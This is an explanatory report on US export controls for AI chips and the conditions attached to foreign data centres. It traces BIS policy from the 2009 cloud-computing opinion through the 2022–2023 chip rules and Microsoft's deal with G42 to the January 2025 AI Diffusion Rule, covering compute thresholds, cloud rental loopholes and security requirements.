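# Conditioning AI Chip Sales on US Control of Foreign Data Centres

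## The chips, the data centres and what a seller may want to control

The United States restricts exports of the processors that companies use to train and run advanced AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the restrictions, gives mainly military reasons for them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which followed another major chip rule in 2022, says that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance.

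A chip goes on working for years after the sale, though. Its new owner can resell it, ship it over a border, or leave it where it is and rent it by the hour to somebody on another continent. US officials have therefore tried to attach conditions to what happens afterwards: who may own the data centre, who may run it, who may log in. Some of these conditions the seller can enforce, and some it can only ask for. ("The seller" is really two parties: the company that takes the money, most often Nvidia, and the US government, whose permission that company needs. They do not always want the same thing.)

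### Why AI chips come in thousands

An AI chip multiplies matrices, which are large tables of numbers, very fast. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, rely heavily on matrices (Qualcomm, 2025), and training or using a network is mostly a matter of multiplying them together. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 does thousands of these multiplications at once.

One chip is still far too slow to train the most advanced models. A US rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, set its threshold for such models at 10^26 training operations, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). An H100 can theoretically do at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one chip would take roughly 3,200 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand chips would take just under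 four months, and longer in practice, because chips are idle for a good part of the time while data reaches them.

Limited memory is another reason to keep the chips together. University of Tübingen's *H100*, a specification table for a university computing cluster, lists the chip's memory as 80 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so storing it would fill 25 chips and leave no memory for computation. Engineers therefore split the model and its training data across many chips, which have to exchange partial results repeatedly. This requires very fast links, which are easiest to provide when all the chips are in one place.

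Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and for many models a handful of chips can serve one copy. A company that only wants to run models can therefore rent small amounts from many providers. Training a frontier model requires a large block of linked chips for months, which is hard for the provider renting them out to overlook.

### Who is who in a data centre

People talk about "the data centre" as if one company stood behind it. Sometimes one does. But in BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a set of answers to exporters' questions, the agency acknowledged that different parties may own the site, guard it, own the chips, handle the security of the computer systems and have access to the computing power. Add the middlemen who sell that power and the typical cast looks like this:

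| Party | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | Who comes and goes, how much electricity each hall draws | Lock doors, cut power; it normally has no login |
| Owner of the chips | Purchase papers, serial numbers, its contract with the operator | Sell, move or repossess the hardware |
| Operator | The state of the machines, network traffic, which account has which machines | Open and close accounts, isolate machines, sometimes copy data |
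| Cloud provider | The customer's stated name, payments, hours used | Refuse or suspend a customer |
| Reseller | Its own customers, whom the cloud provider may never meet | Pass capacity on, or stop doing so |
| Tenant | Its own programs and data | Train or run models, share its login with others |
| Final user | The results, or the whole job if it has the tenant's login | Keep whatever the work produced |

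The operator, the company that runs the machines day to day and controls administrative access, has the strongest position in this list. But if a tenant rents whole machines and installs its own software, the operator can watch power draw and traffic from outside but may not know what the machines are being used for. If the tenant came through a reseller, the operator may not know who the customer is either.

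Suppose a local property company owns a building in Southeast Asia, an investment fund owns the chips, a third firm operates them, and a reseller rents a block to a newly founded company whose engineers all work for somebody else. The fund signed the papers that US officials can read, and the reseller has met the customer, but neither can see what the machines are doing. BIS ran into this problem when it wrote its 2025 answers. It wanted the owner of the chips to apply for advance approval, and it told applicants who could not vouch for everything to name the other companies involved. It might then ask those companies for written assurances.

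### How US law applies to a chip that has already left

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter on their scope, covers US-origin items "wherever located", so a sale does not end American jurisdiction. The chapter distinguishes three events:

- An **export** is a shipment or transmission out of the United States.
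- A **reexport** is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another.
- An **in-country transfer** is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country.

If a firm in Texas ships a server to Malaysia, that is an export. If the Malaysian buyer sends it on to China, that is a reexport, and if the buyer sells it to another buyer in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. Each can require a US licence, even when no American takes part.

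Most advanced AI chips are made outside the United States, however. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes the H100. BIS closes this gap with its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. The rule covers a foreign-made chip on the control list if the chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that has such a product as a major component. Since chip factories everywhere depend on American design software and machinery, the rule covers nearly every chip of interest. BIS applies it worldwide, and the November 2026 rule on remote access left that scope in place, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS also applies a test by value to foreign products with American parts, explained in its *Guidance to the Commerce Department's Reexport Controls*. US rules ordinarily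 apply once controlled US content exceeds 25 per cent of the product's value, or 10 per cent for a few destinations such as Iran.

An item can fall under US jurisdiction without every shipment of it needing a licence. Whether a shipment needs one depends on the item, the use, the parties and the country. BIS sorts countries into groups, two of which matter here. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* takes its members from a State Department list, which prevails if the two differ. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules name it separately. Country Group A:5 contains close partners such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Its members can receive many sensitive goods without an individual licence under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, provided the recipient first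 signs a statement about what it will do with them.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that an exporter needs a licence to supply AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in D:5 or Macau, wherever the company itself is located. For example, the rule treats a Beijing firm's Singapore subsidiary as Chinese.

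When a customer in Beijing rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays in its rack under the same owner, and only data crosses a border. From 2009, BIS took the view that renting out computing power was not an export. But an export need not involve physical movement. For certain spacecraft, BIS counts a transfer of "registration, control, or ownership" as an export or reexport, even if the satellite stays in its orbit. The definitions contain no such clause for computers.

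### Counting computing power

Chips differ a great deal in strength, so a rule that counted chips would soon be out of date. BIS counts total processing performance (TPP) instead:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, added up over all its processing units. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts that as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS may be the figure on the chip's datasheet, as BIS noted in 2023. The bit length is the size of the numbers in bits.

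The datasheet figure needs some care. For the H100, University of Tübingen lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with an asterisk: the number assumes "sparsity", a trick in which the chip skips over zeros that engineers have deliberately put into the matrix. For a dense matrix, one without that modification, the value is half, or about 990. TPP uses the dense value:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

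With 8-bit numbers the H100 does twice as many operations a second, about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same 15,800. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip's score from doubling whenever somebody measures it on smaller numbers.

TPP can also be added up across chips, and licence applicants are instructed to do this, according to CustomsMobile, a site that mirrors US regulations. The January 2025 rule exempted small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year, which the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster. Dividing that limit by the H100's TPP gives 1,699, so the White House evidently based its estimate on H100s. The 12 million TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

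### What the seller may lose

**The chips may move.** Diversion means that the hardware goes to a place or an owner that the US government did not approve. It is usually illegal already, as an unlicensed reexport or in-country transfer, so the main difficulty is detecting it. A diverted chip leaves an empty space in a rack, which someone allowed to inspect the data centre could see.

**Chips may stay in place and still serve a restricted customer.** In cloud leakage, a restricted company rents remote access to computing power that it may not buy as hardware, so an inspection would still find every chip in place. BIS (2026) described its November rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Remote use also differs from diversion in that the provider can end it quickly by closing the account, although the customer keeps any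 model it has already trained.

**Somebody may steal a model from the site.** A model's weights are its parameters after training, and whoever copies them has the model. The trillion-parameter model from the earlier example would fit on a single large disk. The victim would be the AI company that put its model on the machines, and the thief could be an outside hacker, a member of the operator's staff or a local security service with access to the building. The original stays in place, and no one can take the copy back. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish them. The November 2026 rule removed that control, according to Morrison Foerster.

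A measure that prevents one of these losses may not prevent the others. Counting the chips every month detects diversion but not the other two. Strict checks on tenants help against cloud leakage, but not against a dishonest engineer with administrator access.

### What the seller can do about it

The oldest form of control is a legal condition, in which the buyer promises something in return for permission. A typical example is the statement that BIS requires under Strategic Trade Authorization. The recipient agrees not to pass the goods to any prohibited destination or user, or for any prohibited use, and to give the US government its records on request. For some military and space items, it also agrees to let American officials check how it uses them.

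The value of such a condition depends a lot on where and when someone has to carry it out. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) on certain chip sales to China requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The seller can enforce this completely, because it can hold back any shipment that hasn't been tested. The rule also requires the recipient to run rigorous know-your-customer checks (finding out who a customer is and who owns it) to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The recipient has to do this after delivery, in a building the seller doesn't control. BIS can punish a breach if it learns of one, and can refuse the next licence. Refusal is a serious threat to a company that needs more chips, but a weak one to a shell company that already has the chips it wanted. BIS may also carry out checks after shipment,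 but its officials are to act, as far as possible, consistently with the host country's laws.

A second approach is to control who runs or owns the site, for instance by requiring an American operator. This gives administrative access to a company that US courts can reach and that has a large business at home to protect. The operator can close an account the same day, while a regulator would need months. But it must obey local law as well as US export rules, so the host government can make its own demands. Ownership is weaker than operation in one respect, because a parent company can hold all the shares and still know very little about who is using the site's computers.

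The remaining means of control is the hardware itself. A chip could help prove its location (location verification) or encrypt its memory so that even the operator's staff cannot read a model's weights. Such features depend less on the buyer's good faith than a promise does. But the designer has to build them in or add them through a software update, and a buyer with physical access to the chip can spend as long as it likes trying to defeat them. Location verification would also not help against cloud leakage, because a chip rented out remotely is still where its owner says it is.

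## 2009 to 2024: renting computing power was not treated as an export

BIS's view that renting out computing power is not an export goes back to a four-page letter. In October 2008 an enquirer had sent the agency five questions about a fairly new kind of business, in which customers ran programs on somebody else's computers over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that the service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A customer who sends in data and gets back an answer has received none of these from the provider. (If the provider did send something controlled along the way, such as special access software or an unpublished manual, that was an export like any other.)

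The results of the computation may well leave the United States. BIS reasoned that the customer gets the main benefit when they do, so the provider is not the exporter unless it acts as the customer's agent. A foreign customer could not be the exporter either, because the definition requires an exporter to be in the United States.

Providers did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, but they were still subject to an older rule on services. Under that rule, a "US person" (an American, a US company or anybody inside the United States) needs a licence for work that they know will directly assist missile projects in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS confirmed that renting out computers could fall under this rule. But the rule applies only if the provider knows that its service will give such help, or is aware that this is highly probable, and the enquirer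 had told BIS that providers could not see which application a customer was running.

In 2009, BIS decided not to apply an existing condition on remote use to cloud computing. Under a licence exception, exporters could ship certain computers without an individual licence as long as nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had no access to them, "either physically or computationally". BIS explained that it had meant this condition for individual machines whose users could be identified. Cloud software used whatever machines were free, so the condition would also have restricted computers that had not been shipped under the exception. This reasoning suits a 2009 cloud better than a modern AI cluster, where a company training a large model uses a fixed block of chips for weeks and the provider knows which ones they are.

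The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same logic to software that people use online without downloading it. DeButts (2014) counted this as BIS's third opinion on cloud services. It went further than the first. A US company could send certain restricted encryption software to a private firm abroad, which could then let foreign government agencies use it remotely, even agencies that would have needed a licence to receive a copy. The software stayed where it was, so BIS saw no reexport. Cloud leakage works the same way, with an H100 in place of the encryption software.

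### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence to send advanced AI chips to China or transfer them within the country, and said it would review most applications with a presumption of denial. It said its purpose was to restrict China's "access to advanced computing", but the licence requirement applied to moving chips. A related control on supercomputers covered only machines located in China or destined for it.

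In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022) told exporters that the rule covered chips that performed more than 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. That speed is 4,800 on the TPP scale (300 × 16), less than a third of the H100's score. Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS, also said that the United States now wanted as large a lead as possible in such technologies, where it had once been content to stay somewhat ahead.

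Because the 2022 rule went by destination, a Chinese company could still buy the chips for a data centre of its own in another country. BIS closed that route in October 2023, citing credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. Its new rule introduced the test by headquarters or ultimate parent, and also covered more types of chip and many more countries. It did not cover rental:

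| What a Chinese company wanted | After October 2022 | After October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered to China | Licence needed, refusal likely | Licence needed, refusal likely |
| Chips for its own data centre in a third country | Generally no licence needed | Licence needed |
| The same chips, rented from a non-Chinese provider | Generally no licence needed | Generally no licence needed |

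The word "generally" in the last row refers to the limits on US persons, which had expanded since 2009 to cover support for foreign military intelligence. Ordinary commercial renting was lawful. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) confirms that until November 2026 US export controls did not stop data centres from offering remote access to customers in places where shipping the same chips would have required a licence.

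BIS knew about the gap. One commenter on the 2022 rule cited the 2009 letter and pointed out that Chinese users could move their work to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States. In its 2023 reply, BIS wrote that it was "also concerned" and was still considering a regulatory response.

Meanwhile, BIS asked the public for comment, mainly on infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of machines on which customers install their own software. It asked what further rules might be warranted when customers use such machines to develop large AI models with dangerous capabilities, how a provider would recognise that a customer was doing so, and what the provider could do about it without much disruption to its business. It also asked how exporters could find out where a foreign company had its headquarters or ultimate parent.

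BIS also asked about a hardware solution. A manufacturer might build chips that work together only in groups of, say, 256, with a very slow connection to anything outside the group, and BIS might then exempt them from the controls. The limit would restrict customers who rent the chips as much as those who own them, though both could still use them for small and medium-sized models. BIS asked whether anyone could make the limit hard to remove.

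### The case for renting

Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Janet Egan, then a student at Harvard, made the fullest argument for renting in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023), a reply to BIS's main question. They compared what a government can control when chips are sold and when they are rented. A government can decide where a physical chip is first shipped, but after that it has no direct control over resale and cannot see what the chip is doing or stop it. A cloud provider gives customers only the use of a chip at a given moment. It records customers' hours of use to bill them, and it can close their accounts.

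They also thought that providers would notice the training runs that matter most. They defined these as runs of 10^26 operations, the threshold that President Biden had set in an executive order that October for reporting large models. To finish such a run in 60 days, with the chips at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, a developer would need about 48,000 H100s. Renting them would cost roughly $350 million at five dollars per chip-hour. According to Heim and Egan, anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider.

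A provider could learn something about a customer's work without reading the customer's data. In training, thousands of chips exchange results at regular intervals, and most of the traffic stays inside the cluster. When a company runs a finished model for the public, data flows out constantly to many addresses, and demand may dip at night.

Heim and Egan therefore advised against a ban on Chinese customers. They proposed know-your-customer checks for anybody using computing power above the threshold, and a ban on providing that much to companies on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations. Providers would also report every six months how much computing power each region was using below the threshold. If the models turned out to be dangerous, the government could quickly tighten the rules on rented computing power, which it cannot do for chips already in China. *Governing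 Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined the wider role of computing providers as intermediaries in AI regulation.

In *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, published in 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dohmen, Feldgoise, Weinstein and Fist reached a similar conclusion through a more legal analysis. They looked for a way to stop anyone in China from renting a controlled chip. Because services were not subject to the EAR, the only legal basis they found was the rules on US persons. They wrote that BIS "arguably" had the power to extend those rules to cloud services, but recommended against doing so for the whole of China, because foreign providers could take Americans off their China sales teams and US companies would bear most of the cost.

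The second part of the CSET study considered a narrower rule against serving Chinese military, security and intelligence users, regardless of which chips they used. Congress had given BIS authority for such a rule in December 2022, but BIS had not yet used it. The rule would be hard to apply because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" deliberately blurs the line between these users and commercial ones. The study judged it nearly impossible to be confident that any Chinese company was purely commercial.

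CSET (2024) repeated the advice against a ban in its own answer to BIS. It judged that few Chinese companies were likely to be renting controlled chips from American providers, partly because China's data law made it hard to send some data abroad and partly because the gap in computing power was still small. It warned that a ban would give Chinese chip designers more domestic customers and deprive Washington of a source of information about Chinese AI. A ban would also send business to providers outside the United States, such as Yotta in India, which had ordered 16,000 H100s for delivery by July 2024. India did not need a licence for them.

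### The case against it

Others considered these arguments irrelevant, because the US government controlled the chips for what people could compute with them, and someone who rents a chip can compute the same things as its owner. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes this as the core rationale for cloud controls, since it makes no sense to restrict the sale of a chip and then let the same customer use it remotely. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CSET study, told Inside AI Policy (2023) that some factions wanted to cut China off from both chips and cloud computing. His organisation, the Center for a New American Security, preferred a "surgical" approach with thresholds.

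Renting can also help a restricted company indirectly. Heim and Egan themselves warned that Chinese developers might send many small jobs abroad to free their domestic chips for training. This would increase China's total computing power, even though no single job would look alarming.

CSET's estimate from early 2024 is now out of date, though CSET did warn that renting might become a bigger problem as the gap between American and Chinese chips widened. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis of a bill to bring remote access under export controls, discusses later reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. If so, renting would add about 60 per cent to the advanced computing power otherwise available to China.

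To some extent the two camps were comparing renting with different alternatives. Renting a chip to a Chinese company is clearly safer than selling it one, but after October 2022 BIS would normally have refused the sale. Compared with no access at all, renting gives the company more computing power. The case for allowing it must then be that the company would get the power from a foreign provider anyway, or that being able to monitor the company justifies giving it that power.

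### Who could switch it off, and when

Rented access technically "can be switched off", but the US government can rely on this only if the provider also meets many conditions.

The US can control whom a cloud provider serves only if US law applies to the provider. One of CSET's examples is a French company with a data centre in Indonesia. If no US person takes part in the sale, the US government has no authority over whom the company serves. It could threaten to withhold future chips, which Heim and Egan mention as a way of winning cooperation, but that is much weaker than being able to cut off a customer's access directly. Even an American cloud company was only partly covered, because its separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries were not US persons, although their American staff and directors were.

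A provider within reach of US rules can turn away a restricted customer only if it knows who the customer is, and under the 2009 letter the EAR did not require it to find out. A restricted company could rent through a shell company, or split its work among several providers so that it looked like a small customer to each. Heim and Egan proposed checks on who owns and runs the customer against the first tactic, and a private way for providers to compare large accounts against the second. Neither was legally required at the time. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed making US providers verify their foreign customers' identities. The software industry association SIIA (2024), answering BIS's question that same month, objected that overlapping rules would weaken American companies.

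The provider must also be willing to lose the revenue, or have an order that it cannot refuse. Heim and Egan expected some companies to do only what the law literally required, and for most commercial rentals the law required nothing. So in these years the provider decided whether to cut off a customer. BIS could license the sale of the chips and punish US persons who knowingly helped with a few kinds of prohibited work, but otherwise it could only ask providers to act.

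Timing also matters, because nobody can undo training that has already happened. Suppose a provider discovers on day 45 of a 60-day training run that its tenant is a front for a restricted company, and closes the account within the hour. The tenant has already used three quarters of the planned computation. Engineers save copies of a model during training, so the tenant may also have downloaded a recent one. The provider can't delete that copy, and the tenant can finish training it elsewhere.

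Heim and Egan's scheme was vulnerable to this problem. Providers would set warnings at, for instance, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and would have to complete the identity check once a customer reached the threshold itself. A customer that stopped at 95 per cent would avoid the compulsory check and still have a model almost as large. Heim and Egan wrote that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had probably taken far less than 10^26 operations to train.

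An owner of chips can keep training new models for as long as the hardware lasts, whereas a provider can close a tenant's account and stop it from using those machines to train another. To prevent the first model, the provider has to know who the tenant is before training begins.

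## 2024 to January 2025: the first security conditions on foreign data centres

BIS did not treat renting chips as an export, but it could still restrict the practice by attaching conditions to the licences needed to buy them. The October 2023 rule gave the agency many more chances to do so, because buyers in many countries besides China now needed a licence. A data centre in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), for example, needed one to buy H100s.

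### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company, for a minority stake and a seat on the board. The UAE's national security adviser oversees G42, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024).

Microsoft and G42 also signed the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a contract between the two companies that they wrote in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. In November 2025 Microsoft wrote that the agreement commits both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and know-your-customer checks. G42 had to establish who was using Microsoft's technology, according to Reuters' *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key U.S. chips and AI technology abroad* (2024).

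Holding G42 to the agreement therefore fell first to Microsoft. Microsoft had some leverage, since G42 had agreed to move its data platform and other important systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. But Microsoft had also invested $1.5 billion in G42 and had strong commercial reasons to keep the partnership going.

The US government's own leverage came from its control over the chips. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters that the deal could eventually involve sending advanced chips to the UAE, and a senior Republican congressman warned of the security implications. Axios reported that a House committee had found "extensive ties" between G42 and Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research. G42 promised to remove equipment from China's Huawei and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Those stakes reportedly went to a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan,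 the UAE's national security adviser and G42's chairman.

In September 2024, BIS approved a licence for a site in the UAE that Microsoft itself would operate. The terms are known only from anonymous sources who described them to Axios. They said Microsoft had to deny access to personnel from D:5 countries, anyone on the Entity List and people physically in China, and that nobody could use the chips to train models for people from D:5 countries. People in China could reach the site only over a network, so the licence must have restricted remote access, and this restriction applied to an American company that controlled the accounts.

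Microsoft's Biden-era licences allowed it to build up a modest stock of chips in the UAE, equivalent in computing power to 21,500 A100s, or about 6,800 H100s. The A100, which preceded the H100, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a little under a third of the H100's rate.

### Approving a data centre in advance

Negotiating terms for each licence is slow and leaves a company unsure whether it can get chips for a data centre it has already paid for. BIS already had a faster procedure for some buyers in China and India. Once it had approved a company as a "validated end user", exporters could ship listed goods to that company without individual licences. At the end of September 2024, BIS extended this procedure to data centres in any country where AI chips needed a licence, except those in D:5. A US official said that most applicants would probably come from places such as the Middle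 East (Freifeld 2024, *US sets new rule that could spur AI chips*).

The application requirements, published in the Federal Register (2024), show what BIS thought it needed to know about a foreign data centre:

- **Physical security.** The applicant had to describe the protection at each location, such as round-the-clock monitoring, and explain which employees could reach the machines.
- **Network security.** It had to submit a cybersecurity plan that followed US government standards, a plan for logging and monitoring, a description of its network and a procedure for reporting incidents. A cloud provider also had to show how it managed its tenants' identities and logins.
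- **Customers.** It had to list current and potential customers, unless the law prevented this, and disclose any dealings with organisations on US blacklists. It also had to state how much computing power each type of use would need.
- **Suppliers.** It had to show how it would keep prohibited technology and vendors out of the building.

Once approved, the data centre had to report to BIS every six months on its stock of chips, its customers and what each customer used the computing power for. It also had to let US officials review its records on site. It could not pass the chips to another company in the same country. BIS would add conditions to suit each case, such as a promise not to provide computing power above a set threshold to "entities or countries of concern".

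The customer reports addressed the main weakness of the 2009 arrangement, which did not require a provider to ask who its customer was. But the reports still depended on the provider's honesty and knowledge. If the final user went through a reseller, the provider might list only the reseller. BIS could compare a data centre's stated use with its stated customers, and perhaps notice a start-up with no products renting thousands of chips, but it would see this up to six months late.

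The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State would judge each application, according to BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024). They would also consider the host country, including its export controls and any assurances it had given that the technology would be used safely and securely. A company seeking approval would need its government to talk to the US government. BIS expected only about ten applications.

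### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence for AI chips worldwide, then relaxed the requirement to a different degree for each of three groups of countries.

The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, were in the most favoured group. Companies headquartered and operating there could generally get chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain terms. BIS kept its presumption of denial for D:5 countries and Macau, and every other country fell in between. The favoured list was much shorter than Country Group A:5, so countries such as Poland, Switzerland and India, which had been able to buy freely, now faced limits.

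BIS expressed the limits in TPP. One H100 scores about 15,800, so the country allocation works out as:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

The same division gives the other figures:

| Limit for countries in the middle group | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year, no licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licensed chips for a whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
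| The same, if its government gave assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One national validated end user in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Under the assumptions that Heim and Egan used in 2023, with chips running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, a buyer with 1,700 H100s would need nearly five years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, and a buyer with 50,000 would need about 58 days. So a country that put its entire allocation into a single cluster could just about train a model at the threshold, though by 2027 the leading companies would probably be training far larger ones. BIS said that the allocation would let users develop any model "short of the frontier".

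Yotta's order of 16,000 H100s needed no licence in 2024, but after the change it would have taken up almost a third of India's three-year allocation.

The small-order exception looks easier to abuse. Sellers had to ship directly to the buyer and notify BIS of anything above 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s), but the yearly limit applied to each buyer separately. Ten companies could together receive 17,000 H100s a year, and it would take some investigation to discover if one person secretly controlled all ten. These chips didn't count towards the country allocation, which covered only licensed chips.

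### Universal and national validated end users

Under the allocations in the table, a single approved company could eventually install more than six times as many chips as all the ordinary licence holders in its country combined. BIS confirmed that the company's chips would not count against the country's allocation. It wrote that the country limits were partly meant to encourage companies to seek approval. BIS intended large buyers to accept the security conditions because ordinary licences would not allow them enough chips.

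One of the two kinds of approval was for a **national validated end user**, which could have its headquarters anywhere outside Country Group D:5 and Macau but needed separate approval for each country where it operated. BIS set its allocations about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

A **universal validated end user** had to have its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 partners. One approval covered sites around the world, but the company could place no more than 25 per cent of its computing power outside the favoured countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

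The system limited American operators abroad but still favoured them. An American cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s would have to keep 500,000 at home. It could put 250,000 in the middle group of countries, but no more than 70,000 in the UAE, so it would need at least four countries to use its full quota. Its 70,000 chips in the UAE would still exceed the 50,000 available there to all buyers using ordinary licences combined.

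Both kinds of approved company also agreed that, without BIS's permission, they would not train a closed model above the 10^26 threshold at a site outside the favoured countries, or rent out machines for such training to a company headquartered outside them. Companies in the favoured countries had to sign a similar promise about renting before they could use their licence exception. Running finished models for customers remained lawful, as did selling access to a model through an interface without handing over its weights. BIS did not change its 2009 opinion. The restriction was a condition on whoever received the chips, so a provider that already had all the chips it wanted and never applied for approval made no such promise.

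### What the operator had to do, and what only the host state could do

Most of the security conditions applied to the company. If different companies owned and operated the chips, both needed approval, so an approved owner could not hand the chips to an unvetted operator. Companies had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for ordinary commercial cloud services, and pay an accredited outside assessor to certify this every year. Server halls could not have windows. Guards had to patrol day and night unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of a D:5 country needed an escort to enter.

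Some conditions protected the weights of advanced models from theft. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights through it within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow set of functions, such as answering questions. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, the threshold would be about 127 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection. The condition would therefore have covered almost every useful interface to the machines.

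The operator also had to report its chips by type and site every six months, and applicants for national approval had to explain how they could verify that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers. But the January rule required less information about customers than the previous autumn's programme had. National validated end users still had to list their customers in the regular reports, but no longer had to describe what each one was doing. Universal validated end users no longer had to send a list, though they had to keep usage logs and produce their records if BIS asked. BIS would therefore learn about a suspicious customer mainly if it already had a reason to ask, or if the operator reported the problem.

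Approved companies had to have procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips". An operator can do a lot to prevent theft, but it cannot keep the chips if the host government takes them by court order or military force. It can perhaps wipe the machines and alert the US government. The host state also decides whether American inspectors may enter the country and work there.

BIS therefore wanted commitments from governments too:

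| Arrangement | Conditions on the company | Role of the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2024 licence | Keep out D:5 personnel and blacklisted parties; no training for D:5 users | Consulted on the companies' separate agreement |
| Data centre programme, autumn 2024 | Security plans, customer lists, half-yearly reports, inspection | Assurances on safe use; BIS also considered its export controls |
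| Ordinary licence, January 2025 rule | Submit a firm purchase order; stay within the country's allocation | Could obtain up to double the allocation by giving assurances |
| National validated end user, January 2025 rule | Security standards, audits, chip counts, limits on training | An arrangement with the US government, whose end could cost the company its approval |

BIS was not entirely consistent about whether it required assurances from the host government. In one passage it wrote that it "may" seek them before approving a national validated end user, but in another it made an arrangement between the governments a condition of eligibility.

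BIS also had different penalties for companies and host states. It could withdraw a company's approval, refuse it further chips and punish violations of the EAR. Its main option against a host state that broke its commitments was to stop future shipments, which would also hurt companies there that had followed the rules. BIS gave companies until January 2026 to meet the conditions on building security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, so an approved data centre could have received a year's worth of chips before the strictest terms applied.

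### Would buyers go to Huawei instead?

The chip and cloud companies criticised the rule at once. Ned Finkle, who ran government affairs at Nvidia, argued that it would weaken America's competitive position without making the country safer. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, warned that it would give much of the world market to Chinese competitors. In February 2025 Smith argued similarly for Microsoft that countries in the middle group would turn to China because they could not be sure of getting enough American chips. He objected mainly to the limits on quantity and was willing to keep the security standards.

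The European Commission objected that the rule split the European Union, putting ten members on the favoured list and leaving out the other 17. It argued that selling chips to Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. A government left off the list might well start looking for other suppliers, even if it had no wish to buy from China.

The companies argue that a buyer that reaches its limit, or refuses to let American inspectors in, would order Huawei's Ascend chips instead. Over time, the buyer's engineers would write software for those chips, and Huawei would earn the money to improve them. Once the buyer no longer needed anything from Nvidia, the United States would have lost both the sales and its power to set conditions.

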